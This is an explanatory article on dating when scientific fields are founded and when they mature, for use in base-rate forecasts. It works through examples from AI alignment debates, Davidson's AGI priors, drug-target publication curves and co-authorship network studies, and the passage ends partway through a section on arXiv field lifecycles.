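# How to date the founding and maturity of a scientific field

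## What a field-maturation base rate is and why people compute one

A field-maturation base rate is the typical time that past fields of research took to get from founding to maturity. Forecasters use it to predict how long a new field will take, usually when the field has few results and somebody has to decide whether to wait for it. The calculation is little more than an average and a subtraction, and nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what to average.

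One such estimate comes from a debate about AI alignment, the field that develops and tests methods for making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. In February 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a post titled "AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack", arguing that adding skilled researchers to the field hardly shortens the time it needs. One commenter agreed and wrote that major, intellectually demanding new fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. Alignment was maybe 10 to 15 years old, "depending on when we start counting". The commenter concluded that it would take at least another 25 to 35 years before anyone could expect "even a modest degree of maturity and applicability".

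The reader thought that a field's founders have ideas so compelling that they attract the young talent, and that the first recruits mostly add details to the founders' models. On this account, only after 20 or 30 years does a younger generation produce serious critiques or find common ground between rival founders. The reader could think of no group that had sped this up. The explanation is plausible, but it is about generations of researchers, so the 30-to-40-year figure may be based more on the length of a scientific career than on any count of actual fields.

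The reader's figures imply that alignment needs another 15 to 30 years to mature, but the reader wrote 25 to 35. The shortest remaining time is the quickest maturation minus the oldest age (30 minus 15, or 15 years), and the longest is the slowest maturation minus the youngest age (40 minus 10, or 30 years). To get 25 to 35 from a 30-to-40-year duration, alignment would have to have been five years old. The words "at least" keep the comment from outright contradiction, since a field can always take longer than a minimum, but they don't produce the higher numbers. Counting from 2023, the year of Soares's post, the corrected range is 2038 to 2053, rather than 2048 to 2058. The error puts the earliest date ten years too late, and that date matters most to anyone who needs the field to mature soon.

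The inputs are harder to fix than the slip in subtraction, because the reader named no past fields, no event that started any of them, and no condition for counting a field as mature. The nearest thing to a condition is the phrase "normal science", from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Normal science is research in a field whose members share problems, methods and standards, so they can solve puzzles instead of arguing about foundations. A field whose members do not yet share those things is pre-paradigmatic. But the reader also drew a conclusion about "applicability", which this condition doesn't cover, because a field can be useful without being settled.

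Another participant brought up quantum mechanics, which is about a hundred years old. In this person's experience, many physics professors had given up on understanding what the theory means and just calculated with it, while younger physicists were again willing to discuss interpretation. Someone who cares about working calculations would date the maturity of quantum mechanics many decades earlier than someone who wants agreement on what the theory describes.

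### The terms and the formula

A base rate, in general, is how often something happened, or how long it took, across past cases of the same kind. The past cases are the reference class. Here the reference class is a set of past fields, and the quantity of interest is each field's duration: the years from its founding event to its maturity point. The founding event is whatever event one counts from. The maturity point is the date on which the field first meets a stated condition, the maturity criterion. A field's age is the years from its founding event to today, and its remaining time is the years from today until it meets the criterion. Hence:

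remaining time = duration − age

Nobody knows how long a new field will take to mature, so the forecaster uses the base rate as an estimate. For fields that have already matured, the time is on record.

The uncertainties in the two inputs add up. The reader's durations span ten years and the ages span five, so the estimate of years remaining spans fifteen. Waiting doesn't narrow that range. By December 2026, the same inputs make alignment roughly 14 to 19 years old, with about 11 to 26 years to go.

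Plain subtraction also underestimates the time left, and the error grows as the field gets older. A field that is still immature at 15 can't be one that matures in 10 years, so the shorter durations should be left out of the average. Suppose five past fields, invented for this example, took 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years to mature. Their average is 30, so a 15-year-old field would seem to have 15 years left. Without the ten-year case, the average is 35, which leaves 20 years. For a field aged 35, subtracting from the overall average gives minus 5 years, which can't be a forecast. The two fields that took longer than 35 years average 45, which leaves 10 years. A forecaster with a list of durations can make this correction in a minute, but the reader's comment gives only a range, which isn't enough to make it.

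### What people use the number for

People compute a field-maturation base rate mainly to decide whether slow research is worth starting. Some projects produce useful results within months, but others, such as a general theory of how trained AI systems come to have their goals, might do so only after a field has grown up around them. If that takes eight years, a funder can reasonably begin today, but if it takes forty, the funder needs some reason to think the results will still matter by then.

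Soares was concerned with the part of the wait that more funding can't shorten. He called it serial time, meaning time for work that has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. His post illustrates this with what he called a "crappy toy model". Suppose every leading researcher's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. Then the solution comes 30 years after the first researcher started, and adding researchers with other approaches doesn't bring that date forward.

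Readers of the post pushed back on the model, and their exchange shows why a planner needs to learn from history how much of the wait for a success is a fixed minimum and how much is random. One reader found a fixed 30 years odd and proposed a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 years. Under that assumption, *n* independent approaches produce their first success after 30/*n* years on average, so ten approaches need three years. The gain is the same as if all the researchers had worked together on one project, so it no longer matters that they don't. Another reader answered that Soares's point still holds if each approach needs some minimum time before it can succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that every approach needs 20 years plus a random wait that averages 10. One approach then takes 30 years on average, and the first of ten succeeds after 21, because the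 extra people shorten only the random part.

So the same 30-year average could occur whether hiring helps enormously or barely helps. The spread of durations can provide a little more evidence, since a reference class in which no field matured in under 20 years at least suggests a minimum duration. Under the exponential model, the wait is also memoryless, so if a field hasn't matured after 15 years, its expected remaining wait is still 30 years. Subtracting a field's age from the average duration therefore relies on the assumption, reasonable for most fields, that a field gets closer to maturity as it ages.

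How much a planner should care about how long fields take to mature depends on whether alignment needs a mature science. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that it does. It describes the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI as "quite dim" without some "science of artificial minds", and predicts that such a science would make AI more powerful well before it made alignment solvable. Anyone who accepts that alignment needs this science has to ask how long sciences take to mature. Others think practical work on existing systems can solve alignment through trial and correction, so for them the maturation time is a side issue.

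People also draw opposite conclusions from the same age. The reader who commented on Soares's post thought a field 10 to 15 years old still had decades to go. Others in the same community have found alignment's youth encouraging. They argue that it would be surprising if around a hundred researchers had made much progress in little more than a decade, so the field should recruit thousands more and keep at it for decades.

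That second reading works only if we have decades, and many forecasters now doubt that we do. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also says that an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will likely come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, is less sure. He puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though "not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

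An error of 20 years in the base rate can reverse a decision, but it doesn't always. Suppose a funder expects AI to overtake the experts in five years. If alignment needs another 4 years to mature, slow foundational work is a sensible bet, but if it needs 24, that work will arrive too late. Estimates of 15 and 35 years, however, would lead the funder to the same decision, because both miss the deadline. The error matters when the true figure and the estimate fall on different sides of the deadline.

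Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement, which could move the date itself. Anyone who hopes a pause will give alignment time to mature needs a rough estimate of how long it must last, because a 15-year pause would be a different political undertaking from a 35-year one. The short forecasts may also be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than they allow, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come after 2027. Slow research is one possible fallback, and how long it takes to mature affects how much of a budget it should get.

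### Three choices, in order

The result depends mainly on three choices, the first of which is what counts as the founding event. A field might begin with its first paper, its first conference, its first university department, or its naming, and these can be decades apart. The choice has to be the same for the past fields and the new one, because the formula uses the founding date to calculate both duration and age.

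An invented example shows why this consistency matters. Suppose a past field had its first paper in 1950 and its first department in 1965, and matured in 1990. It took 40 years to mature counting from the paper, or 25 counting from the department. Suppose a new field had its first paper in 2000 and its first department in 2012. In 2026 it is 26 years old counting from the paper, or 14 counting from the department. The remaining time, in years, is as follows.

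| | New field counted from first paper (age 26) | New field counted from first department (age 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Past field counted from first paper (duration 40) | 14 | 26 |
| Past field counted from first department (duration 25) | −1 | 11 |

Counting both fields from the same event gives 14 or 11 more years, so in this example the choice of event hardly matters. Using a different event for each field gives either 26 more years or a predicted maturity date of last year. It is easy to mix events by accident, because people usually get an old field's history from a textbook that celebrates its first paper, but tend to date a new field from the institutions around them.

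The second criterion, for maturity, might require that researchers agree on problems and methods, or that people outside the field can rely on its results. It has to be more specific than "normal science" in the reader's loose sense, so that two people working separately would arrive at about the same year.

The sample of fields comes last because, without a criterion for maturity, nobody can tell which fields met it, which failed and which are still on their way, or whether a list of past fields leaves out the last two kinds. Leaving them out is survivorship bias, and it usually makes the estimated time to maturity too short. Someone who lists fields first will also mostly pick famous ones whose dates they easily remember, and will then be tempted to choose founding events and a criterion that make those dates look tidy.

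## Choosing the founding event

Historians of science date a field's founding from several kinds of event: the first statement of the problem, the first lasting result, the naming of the field, its first institution, conference or journal, the first sustained and funded effort, or the start of its rapid growth. Because measuring from each event measures something different, these dates are not competing estimates of a single true founding date.

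Genetics makes a good test case because it had a clear practical application. Breeders who cross inbred lines of maize can get plants that outyield ordinary varieties, and in 1926 Henry A. Wallace and his partners founded the Hi-Bred Corn Company in Iowa to sell the seed. The table shows the number of years from each of six possible founding events of genetics to the founding of that company.

| Event in genetics | Year | Years to 1926 |
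|---|---|---|
| Gregor Mendel's paper on inheritance in peas | 1866 | 60 |
| Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns rediscover Mendel's rules | 1900 | 26 |
| The Carnegie Institution opens a research station at Cold Spring Harbor | 1904 | 22 |
| William Bateson proposes the word "genetics" | 1905 | 21 |
| First issue of the *Journal of Genetics* | 1910 | 16 |
| Alfred Sturtevant's map of genes on a fruit-fly chromosome | 1913 | 13 |

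So genetics took either 13 or 60 years to produce commercial hybrid maize, depending on the founding event chosen. These dates are themselves approximate. Mendel presented his paper in 1865, a year before it was published, and Bateson used the word "genetics" in a private letter in 1905 but in public only in 1906. The end date of 1926 is also approximate, since some farmers bought hybrid seed earlier and most of those in the Corn Belt switched only in the 1930s. But a different end date would not affect the differences between rows, because every row would change by the same amount.

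### What each event measures

Counting from the first statement of the problem measures how long an idea takes to produce results, including any years when nobody works on it. The date is easy to check because the statement usually appears in a dated text, but somebody nearly always said it earlier. Imre Festetics, a Hungarian sheep breeder, wrote about "genetic laws" in 1819, which would make the wait for hybrid maize 107 years. Historians also disagree about whether Mendel was studying heredity in general or only how hybrids behave, so treating his paper as the first statement of the problem requires reading some later ideas into it.

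A first lasting result is better evidence that real work has begun, but it can only be identified in hindsight, so nobody can be sure of it in a young field. Nobody in 1870 could have picked out Mendel's paper, for example. Even in hindsight, the result chosen can be too late. Sturtevant's 1913 map showed that genes sit in a line along a chromosome, and a textbook could reasonably begin modern genetics there. But George Shull had already described the crossing of inbred maize lines in 1908. Counting from 1913 leaves out the work that led to the payoff, so the total of 13 years is too low.

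The date a field was named is the easiest to find, and it marks when someone thought the subject was separate enough to need a name. The name often comes late. Bateson coined "genetics" in 1905, after he had been promoting Mendel's rules for five years. A name can also come before most of the work, as "artificial intelligence" did in a 1955 proposal seeking money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

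Institutions, conferences and journals show that somebody was willing to commit salaries or pages to the field. They leave good records, but they lag behind the research, and institutions choose which anniversaries to celebrate. Dartmouth hosted a fiftieth-anniversary conference for AI in 2006, counting from its own 1956 workshop. It had no particular reason to count from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

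The start of sustained, funded effort is the most relevant event for a funder's decision, because the funder wants to know what will happen if people keep working. It is also the hardest event to date, because "sustained" needs a threshold and the money is often designated for something else. Shull, for example, did his maize work at Carnegie's Station for Experimental Evolution.

Outsiders can see when a field is growing fast, and later methods can date that growth from publication counts. But growth often follows success, so dating the founding from it can leave out the slow, difficult years. It also gives no founding date to a young field that hasn't grown fast yet.

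### The 34 silent years

Between 1866 and 1900 few people cited Mendel's paper, and nobody built a research programme on it. Those 34 years make up 57 percent of the 60-year duration, but they reflect nineteenth-century scientific communication much more than how long genetics takes to develop while people are working on it.

The choice of founding event also affects forecasts about other fields. Suppose a reference class consists of genetics and four invented fields that took 20, 25, 30 and 40 years to mature. The average is 28.2 years if genetics took 26 years, and 35 if it took 60. Dating genetics from Mendel's neglected paper therefore adds almost seven years to the forecast for a field that may be unrelated to genetics.

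Whether that is an error depends on the question. The years of neglect belong in an estimate of how long a new idea takes to become useful, because they are part of the wait, but they should be left out of an estimate for a field that already has researchers and money. If there is a real chance that the field will lose its funding, it is better to estimate that risk separately than to account for it by counting the years when Mendel's work was ignored.

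### Why one rule must serve every field

Let *D* be the average duration of the past fields and *A* the age of the young one, so that remaining time is *D* − *A*. Suppose a new founding rule moves the past fields' founding dates back by *s* years on average, and the young field's back by *a* years. The maturity dates and today's date stay where they were. The average duration becomes *D* + *s*, the age becomes *A* + *a*, and therefore:

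new remaining time = (*D* + *s*) − (*A* + *a*) = old remaining time + (*s* − *a*)

In the earlier example with papers and departments, *s* was 15 and *a* was 12, so switching both fields to first papers added only 3 years, while switching just one added 15 or subtracted 12.

Genetics gives a more extreme case. It took 21 years to mature counting from its name and 60 counting from Mendel. A hypothetical field named in 2010, six years after someone first stated its problem, would be 16 years old in 2026 by its name and 22 by its problem. With genetics as the only precedent, a forecaster who counts both fields from their names would expect the young field to mature in 5 years (21 − 16), and one who counts both from the first statement would expect 38 (60 − 22). Mixing the two starting points gives meaningless figures: 44 years if genetics starts with Mendel and the young field with its name,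 and −1 if the choices are reversed.

But 5 and 38 both come from applying one rule consistently, and they are 33 years apart. Using one rule removes the bookkeeping error, but the choice of rule still matters unless *s* and *a* are equal, meaning that the past fields and the young field had equally long gaps between the two events. There is some reason to expect *s* to be larger than *a* when the rule dates a field from its first statement, because historians have had more than a century to find Mendel but may not yet have found a young field's forerunner. A rule based on first statements will then tend to make the remaining time look too long.

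### A forecast with an adjustable start date

Most forecasters choose a start date with little discussion, but *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes it an explicit input and tries several values. The paper estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money. Building AGI is a single achievement rather than the maturity of a field, but choosing a start date poses the same problem.

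Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do. He treated each year of research as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and lowered his estimate of that chance after each year of failure. He counted failures from what he called the regime start-time, because earlier failures are weak evidence of the chance of success afterwards. For this start-time he mainly used 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop.

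In the version he used most, if the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, the chance in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives:

chance of success within the next *m* years = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

His central value for *N* was 300. There were 64 failed years from 1956 to the end of 2020, and 16 more years would take him to the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then was therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Other start dates gave these results:

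| Start date and reason | *N* = 100 | *N* = 300 | *N* = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956: Dartmouth workshop | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945: first digital computer | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650: philosophers try to express rational thought in symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC: people have always tried to automate their work | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

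The choice among modern founding dates makes little difference when *N* is large, because *N* makes up most of the denominator. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 changes the denominator only from 379 to 335. With plain subtraction, moving the young field's founding date by a year changes the answer by a year. Davidson still needs to choose founding dates consistently, because he chose *N* partly by looking at 11 past technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and measuring those completion times also required start dates.

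An earlier founding date makes the remaining wait longer in Davidson's model but shorter in the subtraction formula. The median remaining wait in Davidson's model is *N* + *n* − 1 years. With *N* at 300, that is 363 more years if AI research began in 1956 and 319 if it began in 2000. Subtraction counts each past year as progress toward a roughly known total, whereas Davidson's model counts it as evidence that the total is longer than hoped. Subtraction makes sense if past durations cluster fairly tightly, but Davidson's reading is more plausible if they are scattered over centuries.

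Davidson's treatment of the start date is still useful, but his probabilities are out of date as a forecast. His overall central estimate, after combining several versions of the model, was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than that implies. His method left out evidence about how close AGI was, which he listed as a weakness, and since 2021 that evidence has come to matter far more than the number of years since Dartmouth.

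### Counting effort instead of years

The bottom row of the table is misleading, as Davidson pointed out, because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. He corrected for this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth, or technological progress (measured by growth in French income per head). With an average year between 1956 and 2020 counted as one trial, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 trials. With *N* at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 then rises from 0.22 percent to around 3 percent, close to the 4.2 percent from a 1956 start.

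Weighting each year by the work done in it would also mostly settle the argument over when genetics began. Almost no work was done in the 34 years between Mendel's paper and its rediscovery, so the weighted duration is close to 26 years from either event. Measuring effort therefore makes the choice of founding event less important, at least when little work was done in the disputed years.

Davidson replaced calendar years with research inputs. In one version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever put into AI. He assumed that this total grew by 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for a typical field, so each calendar year of AI research counted as about two and a half typical years. The 64 failed years become about 159, the 16 future years become about 40, and the formula gives 40/498, or 8 percent. In another version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in the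 largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. His central estimate then rose to 15 percent, partly because he also gave half the weight to a late start.

When a base rate is converted to researcher-years, a past field that took 40 years while growing at 4.3 percent corresponds to a wait of only 16 years in a field growing at 11 percent. This conversion assumes that extra people can stand in for extra years. Soares denied this, arguing that some research has to happen in sequence. Davidson, in comparing possible units, concedes that researcher-years leave out the benefit of spreading research over time.

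The data for counting researcher-years are also poor. Davidson's sources for the growth of AI research ranged from 3 to 21 percent a year, even though the field is recent and well documented. Nobody counted the researchers in most older fields. Researcher-years also still require a start date, because going from zero researchers to one is an infinite percentage increase, so Davidson had to assume that a little relevant work existed before 1956. His results were more sensitive to the start date when he used researcher-years. Moving it to 2000 raised his high estimate from 15 to 25 percent, compared with 9 to 12 percent when he counted calendar years.

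Calendar years are still the more practical unit for a base rate built from historical fields, provided the count starts with sustained work and leaves out long gaps. Effort is a useful check where headcounts exist.

### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

Commenters on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explainer of Davidson's method on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether the method's starting point is meaningful. One reader thought it made no sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut, let alone to give it a probability. This reader argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and that later ones do little better until the prerequisites are in place, after which success comes quickly.

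Another commenter answered with Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for a light-bulb filament. Carbonized cotton thread would have worked earlier if he had tried it earlier, so each test was something like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that the story should start before Edison. Inventors had patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before him, and the first research prototype was nearly 100 years older than the mass-produced bulb. Both descriptions seem right. The two commenters disagreed about the founding event, and that choice determined which model fit. Edison's search looks like a run of similar trials because the prerequisites already existed when it began. The longer history includes the time before they existed, so it looks like a slow climb.

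Davidson had anticipated some of this. The length of a trial is arbitrary, but it strongly affects the result under the simple rule he started from, Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success. One-year trials would have implied a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years of Dartmouth, and one-month trials 99 percent. He instead fixed the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10 percent in the first 20 years, and worked out the first-trial probability from that. Whether trials last a month or a year then makes almost no difference.

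Davidson treated the date of the first trial separately from the length of a trial, and suggested starting the count later. Someone who thinks AI had no chance of success in its first ten years can begin in 1966. He admitted that the real chance would have risen gradually, so he also tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps. The yearly chances in these models started much lower, but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after 20 to 50 years of research. That is a decent defence of the simple model for a field that was already 64 years old, but a much weaker one for a field aged 10 or 15, because the disputed early years are most of its record.

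### Picking and recording a rule

1. Write down what the forecast is for. To estimate how long active research takes, use the start of sustained work as the default.
2. State the rule in one sentence before looking up any dates, with a threshold that two people could apply separately. For example: "the first year from which at least two independent groups worked on the problem without a break of more than five years."
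3. Try it on the young field first. If the event hasn't happened there, or only hindsight could identify it, choose another rule.
4. Apply the same rule to every past field. Record the event as well as the year, because years are easy to get wrong (one table in Davidson's report dates the Dartmouth conference to 1954). Add the source, the earliest and latest dates a reasonable critic might prefer, and the length of any silent period.
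5. Repeat the calculation with a second rule, and report *s* and *a* along with both answers.

Under the example rule, the entry for genetics would read: "Genetics was founded in 1900, when Mendel's rules were rediscovered and continuous work followed in several countries. The earliest alternative date is 1866 and the latest is 1913. The 34 silent years between 1866 and 1900 are excluded."

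## Reading the dates from publications and co-authorship

Even with a carefully worded founding rule, someone must decide which groups were independent and which papers addressed the same problem. Several teams have tried to avoid those decisions by calculating a field's dates from its publication record, so that anyone using the same records and formula gets the same dates. But they still have to use judgment in choosing the formula, database and search terms.

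### Fitting a curve to the literature

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, measured how long scientists had studied a drug's biological target, usually a protein that the drug acts on, before US regulators approved the drug. They used a method called the Technology Innovation Maturation Evaluation (TIME) model. They counted the papers on each target in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and fitted a curve to the logarithm of the running total:

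log *N* = log *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *N* is the running total in year *t*, *L* is the total at which the literature will eventually level off, *r* is the speed of growth, and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the curve. On a logarithmic scale the curve is S-shaped. The model puts a topic's "initiation" where the curve accelerates most, and its "established" point where the curve decelerates most:

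initiation = *t*₀ − acosh(2)/*r*

established = *t*₀ + acosh(2)/*r*

The inverse hyperbolic cosine of 2, acosh(2), is about 1.317. If *r* is 0.1, the initiation and established points are each 13.2 years from the midpoint, so they are about 26 years apart. Log *N* is 21 percent of log *L* at initiation and 79 percent at the established point. A literature that levels off at 10,000 papers therefore has about 7 papers at initiation and about 1,430 at the established point.

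"Established" is a slightly misleading name for that second point, because 86 percent of the papers in this example are still to come. The total is growing by about 15 percent a year, down from a peak of 23 percent, but the number of new papers each year keeps rising for another nine years, from about 220 to about 330.

The initiation point comes at seven papers, so it depends on a very small part of the record. Because early records are messy, McNamee and colleagues start each fit at the first unbroken run of years with publications. That rule leaves out isolated forerunners. It would exclude Mendel's 1866 paper, for example, if PubMed's record of genetics went back that far.

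The 2017 study covered 138 drugs approved from 2010 to 2014. The researchers couldn't confidently identify a target for 17, and the literature for another 19 didn't fit the curve, which left 102. The median initiation date was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. None of the 102 drugs won approval before its target's literature was established. The 29 that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 for the rest.

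That is decent evidence that drug development goes faster when people understand the target better, but weaker evidence that a drug can't succeed early. The sample contains only drugs that won approval, and McNamee and colleagues caution that they haven't shown immaturity causes failure. The exclusions may also have helped produce the result. A literature still growing exponentially has no upper bend to fit, so any drug approved at that stage could easily have been among the 19 left out.

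### Twelve years earlier than the experts

Other researchers had already timed drug development from founding papers they picked by hand. One group measured from the papers that first described a drug's target or the compound that led to it, and found a median of 22 years to approval. For the drugs in both studies, the TIME model's initiation point was on average 12 years before the hand-picked paper. Most of the difference between a 22-year and a 36-year base rate therefore comes from the choice of founding event.

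The computed dates are earlier because they include the work that made a discovery possible, while the hand-picked dates start with the discovery. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, acts on a protein that scientists discovered in the 1980s, but the model puts initiation in 1976, when geneticists were publishing early studies of how the disease is inherited. Either method is valid, but a forecaster has to use the same one for past fields and a new field.

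Expert judgment also affected the choice of curve. McNamee and colleagues tried several equations and preferred the logistic curve, although another S-curve, the exponentiated Gompertz function, fitted slightly better on average. They preferred the logistic curve because its initiation dates more often matched the advances that experts had highlighted in review articles. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a method, but it means that agreement between the model and the experts doesn't independently confirm either.

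### Where the curve stops working

The time from the established point to a usable product varies a lot between areas. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found that regulators approved targeted and biological cancer drugs an average of 14 years after the established point and 44 years after initiation. *The life-cycles of skin replacement technologies* (Climov, Panayi and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to products for burns and wounds. The largest group, scaffolds that help the body regrow skin, had its initiation in 1966 and established point in 2010, but 37 of its 49 products appeared before 2010.

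Regulation probably explains much of the contrast. Nearly all the scaffolds reached the market by routes that required either no advance approval or only evidence that the product was as safe and effective as one already on sale. New drugs must meet much stricter requirements. So the established point isn't a general threshold for usefulness, even within medicine.

Climov and colleagues also concluded that skin replacement was unusually fast, partly because they misread the 25 years in the drug study as the wait after the established point. The 25 years run from initiation to the established point. Going by the medians, approval came about 11 years after that, so the mistake more than doubles the comparison figure.

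The literature on a third group of skin products, those made with living cells, was still growing, and Climov and colleagues couldn't fit the curve to it. Surgeons had been using one of those products since 1981. The underlying problem is that it is hard to predict from early data where a literature will level off. The table shows two curves for an invented field, with ceilings of 10,000 and one million papers.

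| | Ceiling of 10,000 papers | Ceiling of 1,000,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by the start of 2000 | 7 | 7 |
| Papers by mid-2006 | 23 | 22 |
| Papers by early 2013 | 100 | 100 |
| Initiation | start of 2000 | late 2005 |
| Established | early 2026 | late 2036 |

Nobody looking at the record in 2013 could tell these curves apart, but their established points are almost 11 years apart. Their initiation dates also differ, by nearly six years, because the same fit produces both dates. A young field's computed founding date can therefore change as later papers come in. This complicates forecasting with the TIME model, because the formula for remaining time needs the young field's age, and the model can't estimate that age reliably until growth has slowed.

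### When most authors join one network

In *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) studied co-authorship rather than publication counts, and proposed that a field forms when most of its authors belong to one connected network. Two authors are linked if they have ever written a paper together in the field. A new topic usually begins with small groups that have no links between them. As researchers come to share concepts and techniques, they collaborate more widely, and the groups merge into a giant component, in which a chain of co-authors connects each person to every other.

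Bettencourt and Kaiser first measured whether a network gets denser as it grows:

number of links = *A* × (number of authors)^*α*

*A* is a constant for each field, and *α* is the densification exponent. If *α* is 1, links increase in proportion to authors, so the average number of co-authors stays the same as the field grows. If *α* is above 1, doubling the number of authors multiplies that average by 2^(*α* − 1). The giant component appears once the average passes a threshold, which differs from field to field.

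The 2008 report covered eight fields, including cold fusion, the study of supposed nuclear fusion near room temperature. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) covered nine, leaving out cold fusion and adding nanotechnology and sustainability science. It also gave the number of authors in each field when that field's giant component formed.

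| Field | Exponent *α* | Change in co-authors per author when the field doubles | Authors at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | +30% | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | +28% | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | +28% | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | +21% | 6,285 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | +16% | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | +16% | 228 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | +13% | 157 |
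| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | +9% | 61 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% | 18 |
| Cold fusion (2008 report) | 0.99 | none | no transition |

Cold fusion had 1,637 authors, a larger number than eight of the other nine fields had at their transitions, but its co-authorship groups never joined into one large network. Counting only papers or authors would have missed this difference, though the evidence comes from a single failed field.

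The method gives a network size, so a forecaster has to look up the year the field reached it. That year can be much later than the earliest papers. The records for quantum computing begin in 1967, but Bettencourt and Kaiser report that its network didn't become denser until about 1995, when researchers had a shared framework. Dating the field from 1995 would make it about 28 years younger.

It's also unclear whether the transition marks the start or the end of the time from founding to maturity. In 2008 Bettencourt and Kaiser connected it with Kuhn's normal science, which suggests maturity. In 2015 they described it as a sign that a topic had become a full-fledged field, and as something that tends to happen early, which suggests founding. Either use is defensible, but the two would give very different base rates.

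They think the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, because large collections that aren't single fields, such as all US patents, can go through it too. They also suggest that postdoctoral researchers, who change institutions every few years, create many of the links. If so, the test suits fields of the late twentieth century. It would have few links to measure in the early years of genetics, when scientists mostly published alone.

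### Missing papers and expired links

Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, checked whether the pattern holds in fields that weren't selected by hand. They took 189,000 condensed-matter physics papers from arXiv, an online repository of preprints, and used a program to sort them into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, the co-authorship network went through the full sequence, from scattered groups to a loose, tree-like network to a dense one. In another 17 the network stayed tree-like, and in 9 it hardly formed. These counts add up to 48, not 50. Random collections of papers from the same source behaved quite differently, so the pattern isn't just an effect of adding more papers.

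But gaps in the arXiv data caused some of the apparent failures. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with Web of Science, a larger index of published papers, ten experimental topics that had looked fragmented on arXiv formed large networks. Experimentalists post less of their work on arXiv, so many of their co-authorship links were missing there. Citron and Way point out that a well-established field can also lack a dense network if its groups rarely collaborate.

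In the standard test, a co-authorship link never expires. If two people wrote one paper together in 1995 and never collaborated again, they still connect their groups in 2015. When Citron and Way let links expire after two or five years, some giant components formed more slowly, some never formed, and some broke up again. Quantum computing's network stayed connected under the five-year limit because its researchers kept renewing their collaborations.

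Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, found that removing expired links from a co-authorship network can reveal a field's decline. They removed the link between any two authors who hadn't published together again within two years. In research on complex networks, then a growing field, the largest connected group held steady at about 10 percent of all authors. In two fading areas of physics, it fell below 1 percent, even though new papers and new authors kept arriving at a steady rate.

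So even in a thriving field, most authors belong to one network only if old co-authorships count. A field that passes the test may also stop passing it later, which a base rate built from the dates when fields first passed won't show. A forecaster could require the network to last for some number of years, but should expect later dates and fewer qualifying fields as a result.

The search used to collect a field's papers also affects the results. Lee and colleagues defined complex-network research as all papers citing any of five chosen works, the earliest from 1998. The field's record therefore couldn't start before 1998, regardless of any earlier work on networks by mathematicians. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 30,521 carbon nanotube papers up to 2005 in one study and 13,500 up to 2011 in the other. The count for the longer period is smaller, so the two searches must have differed.

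### Rise and fall on arXiv

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, fitted a curve that goes down as well as up. They used about 1.5 million arXiv papers and treated each of 175 subject tags, such as combinatorics or computational complexity, as a field. Because arXiv as a whole was doubling every six years, they measured each field's share of the year's papers instead of its number of papers. They then fitted a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly:

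share in year *t* ∝ *e*^(−*z* − *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*t* − *α*)/*β*

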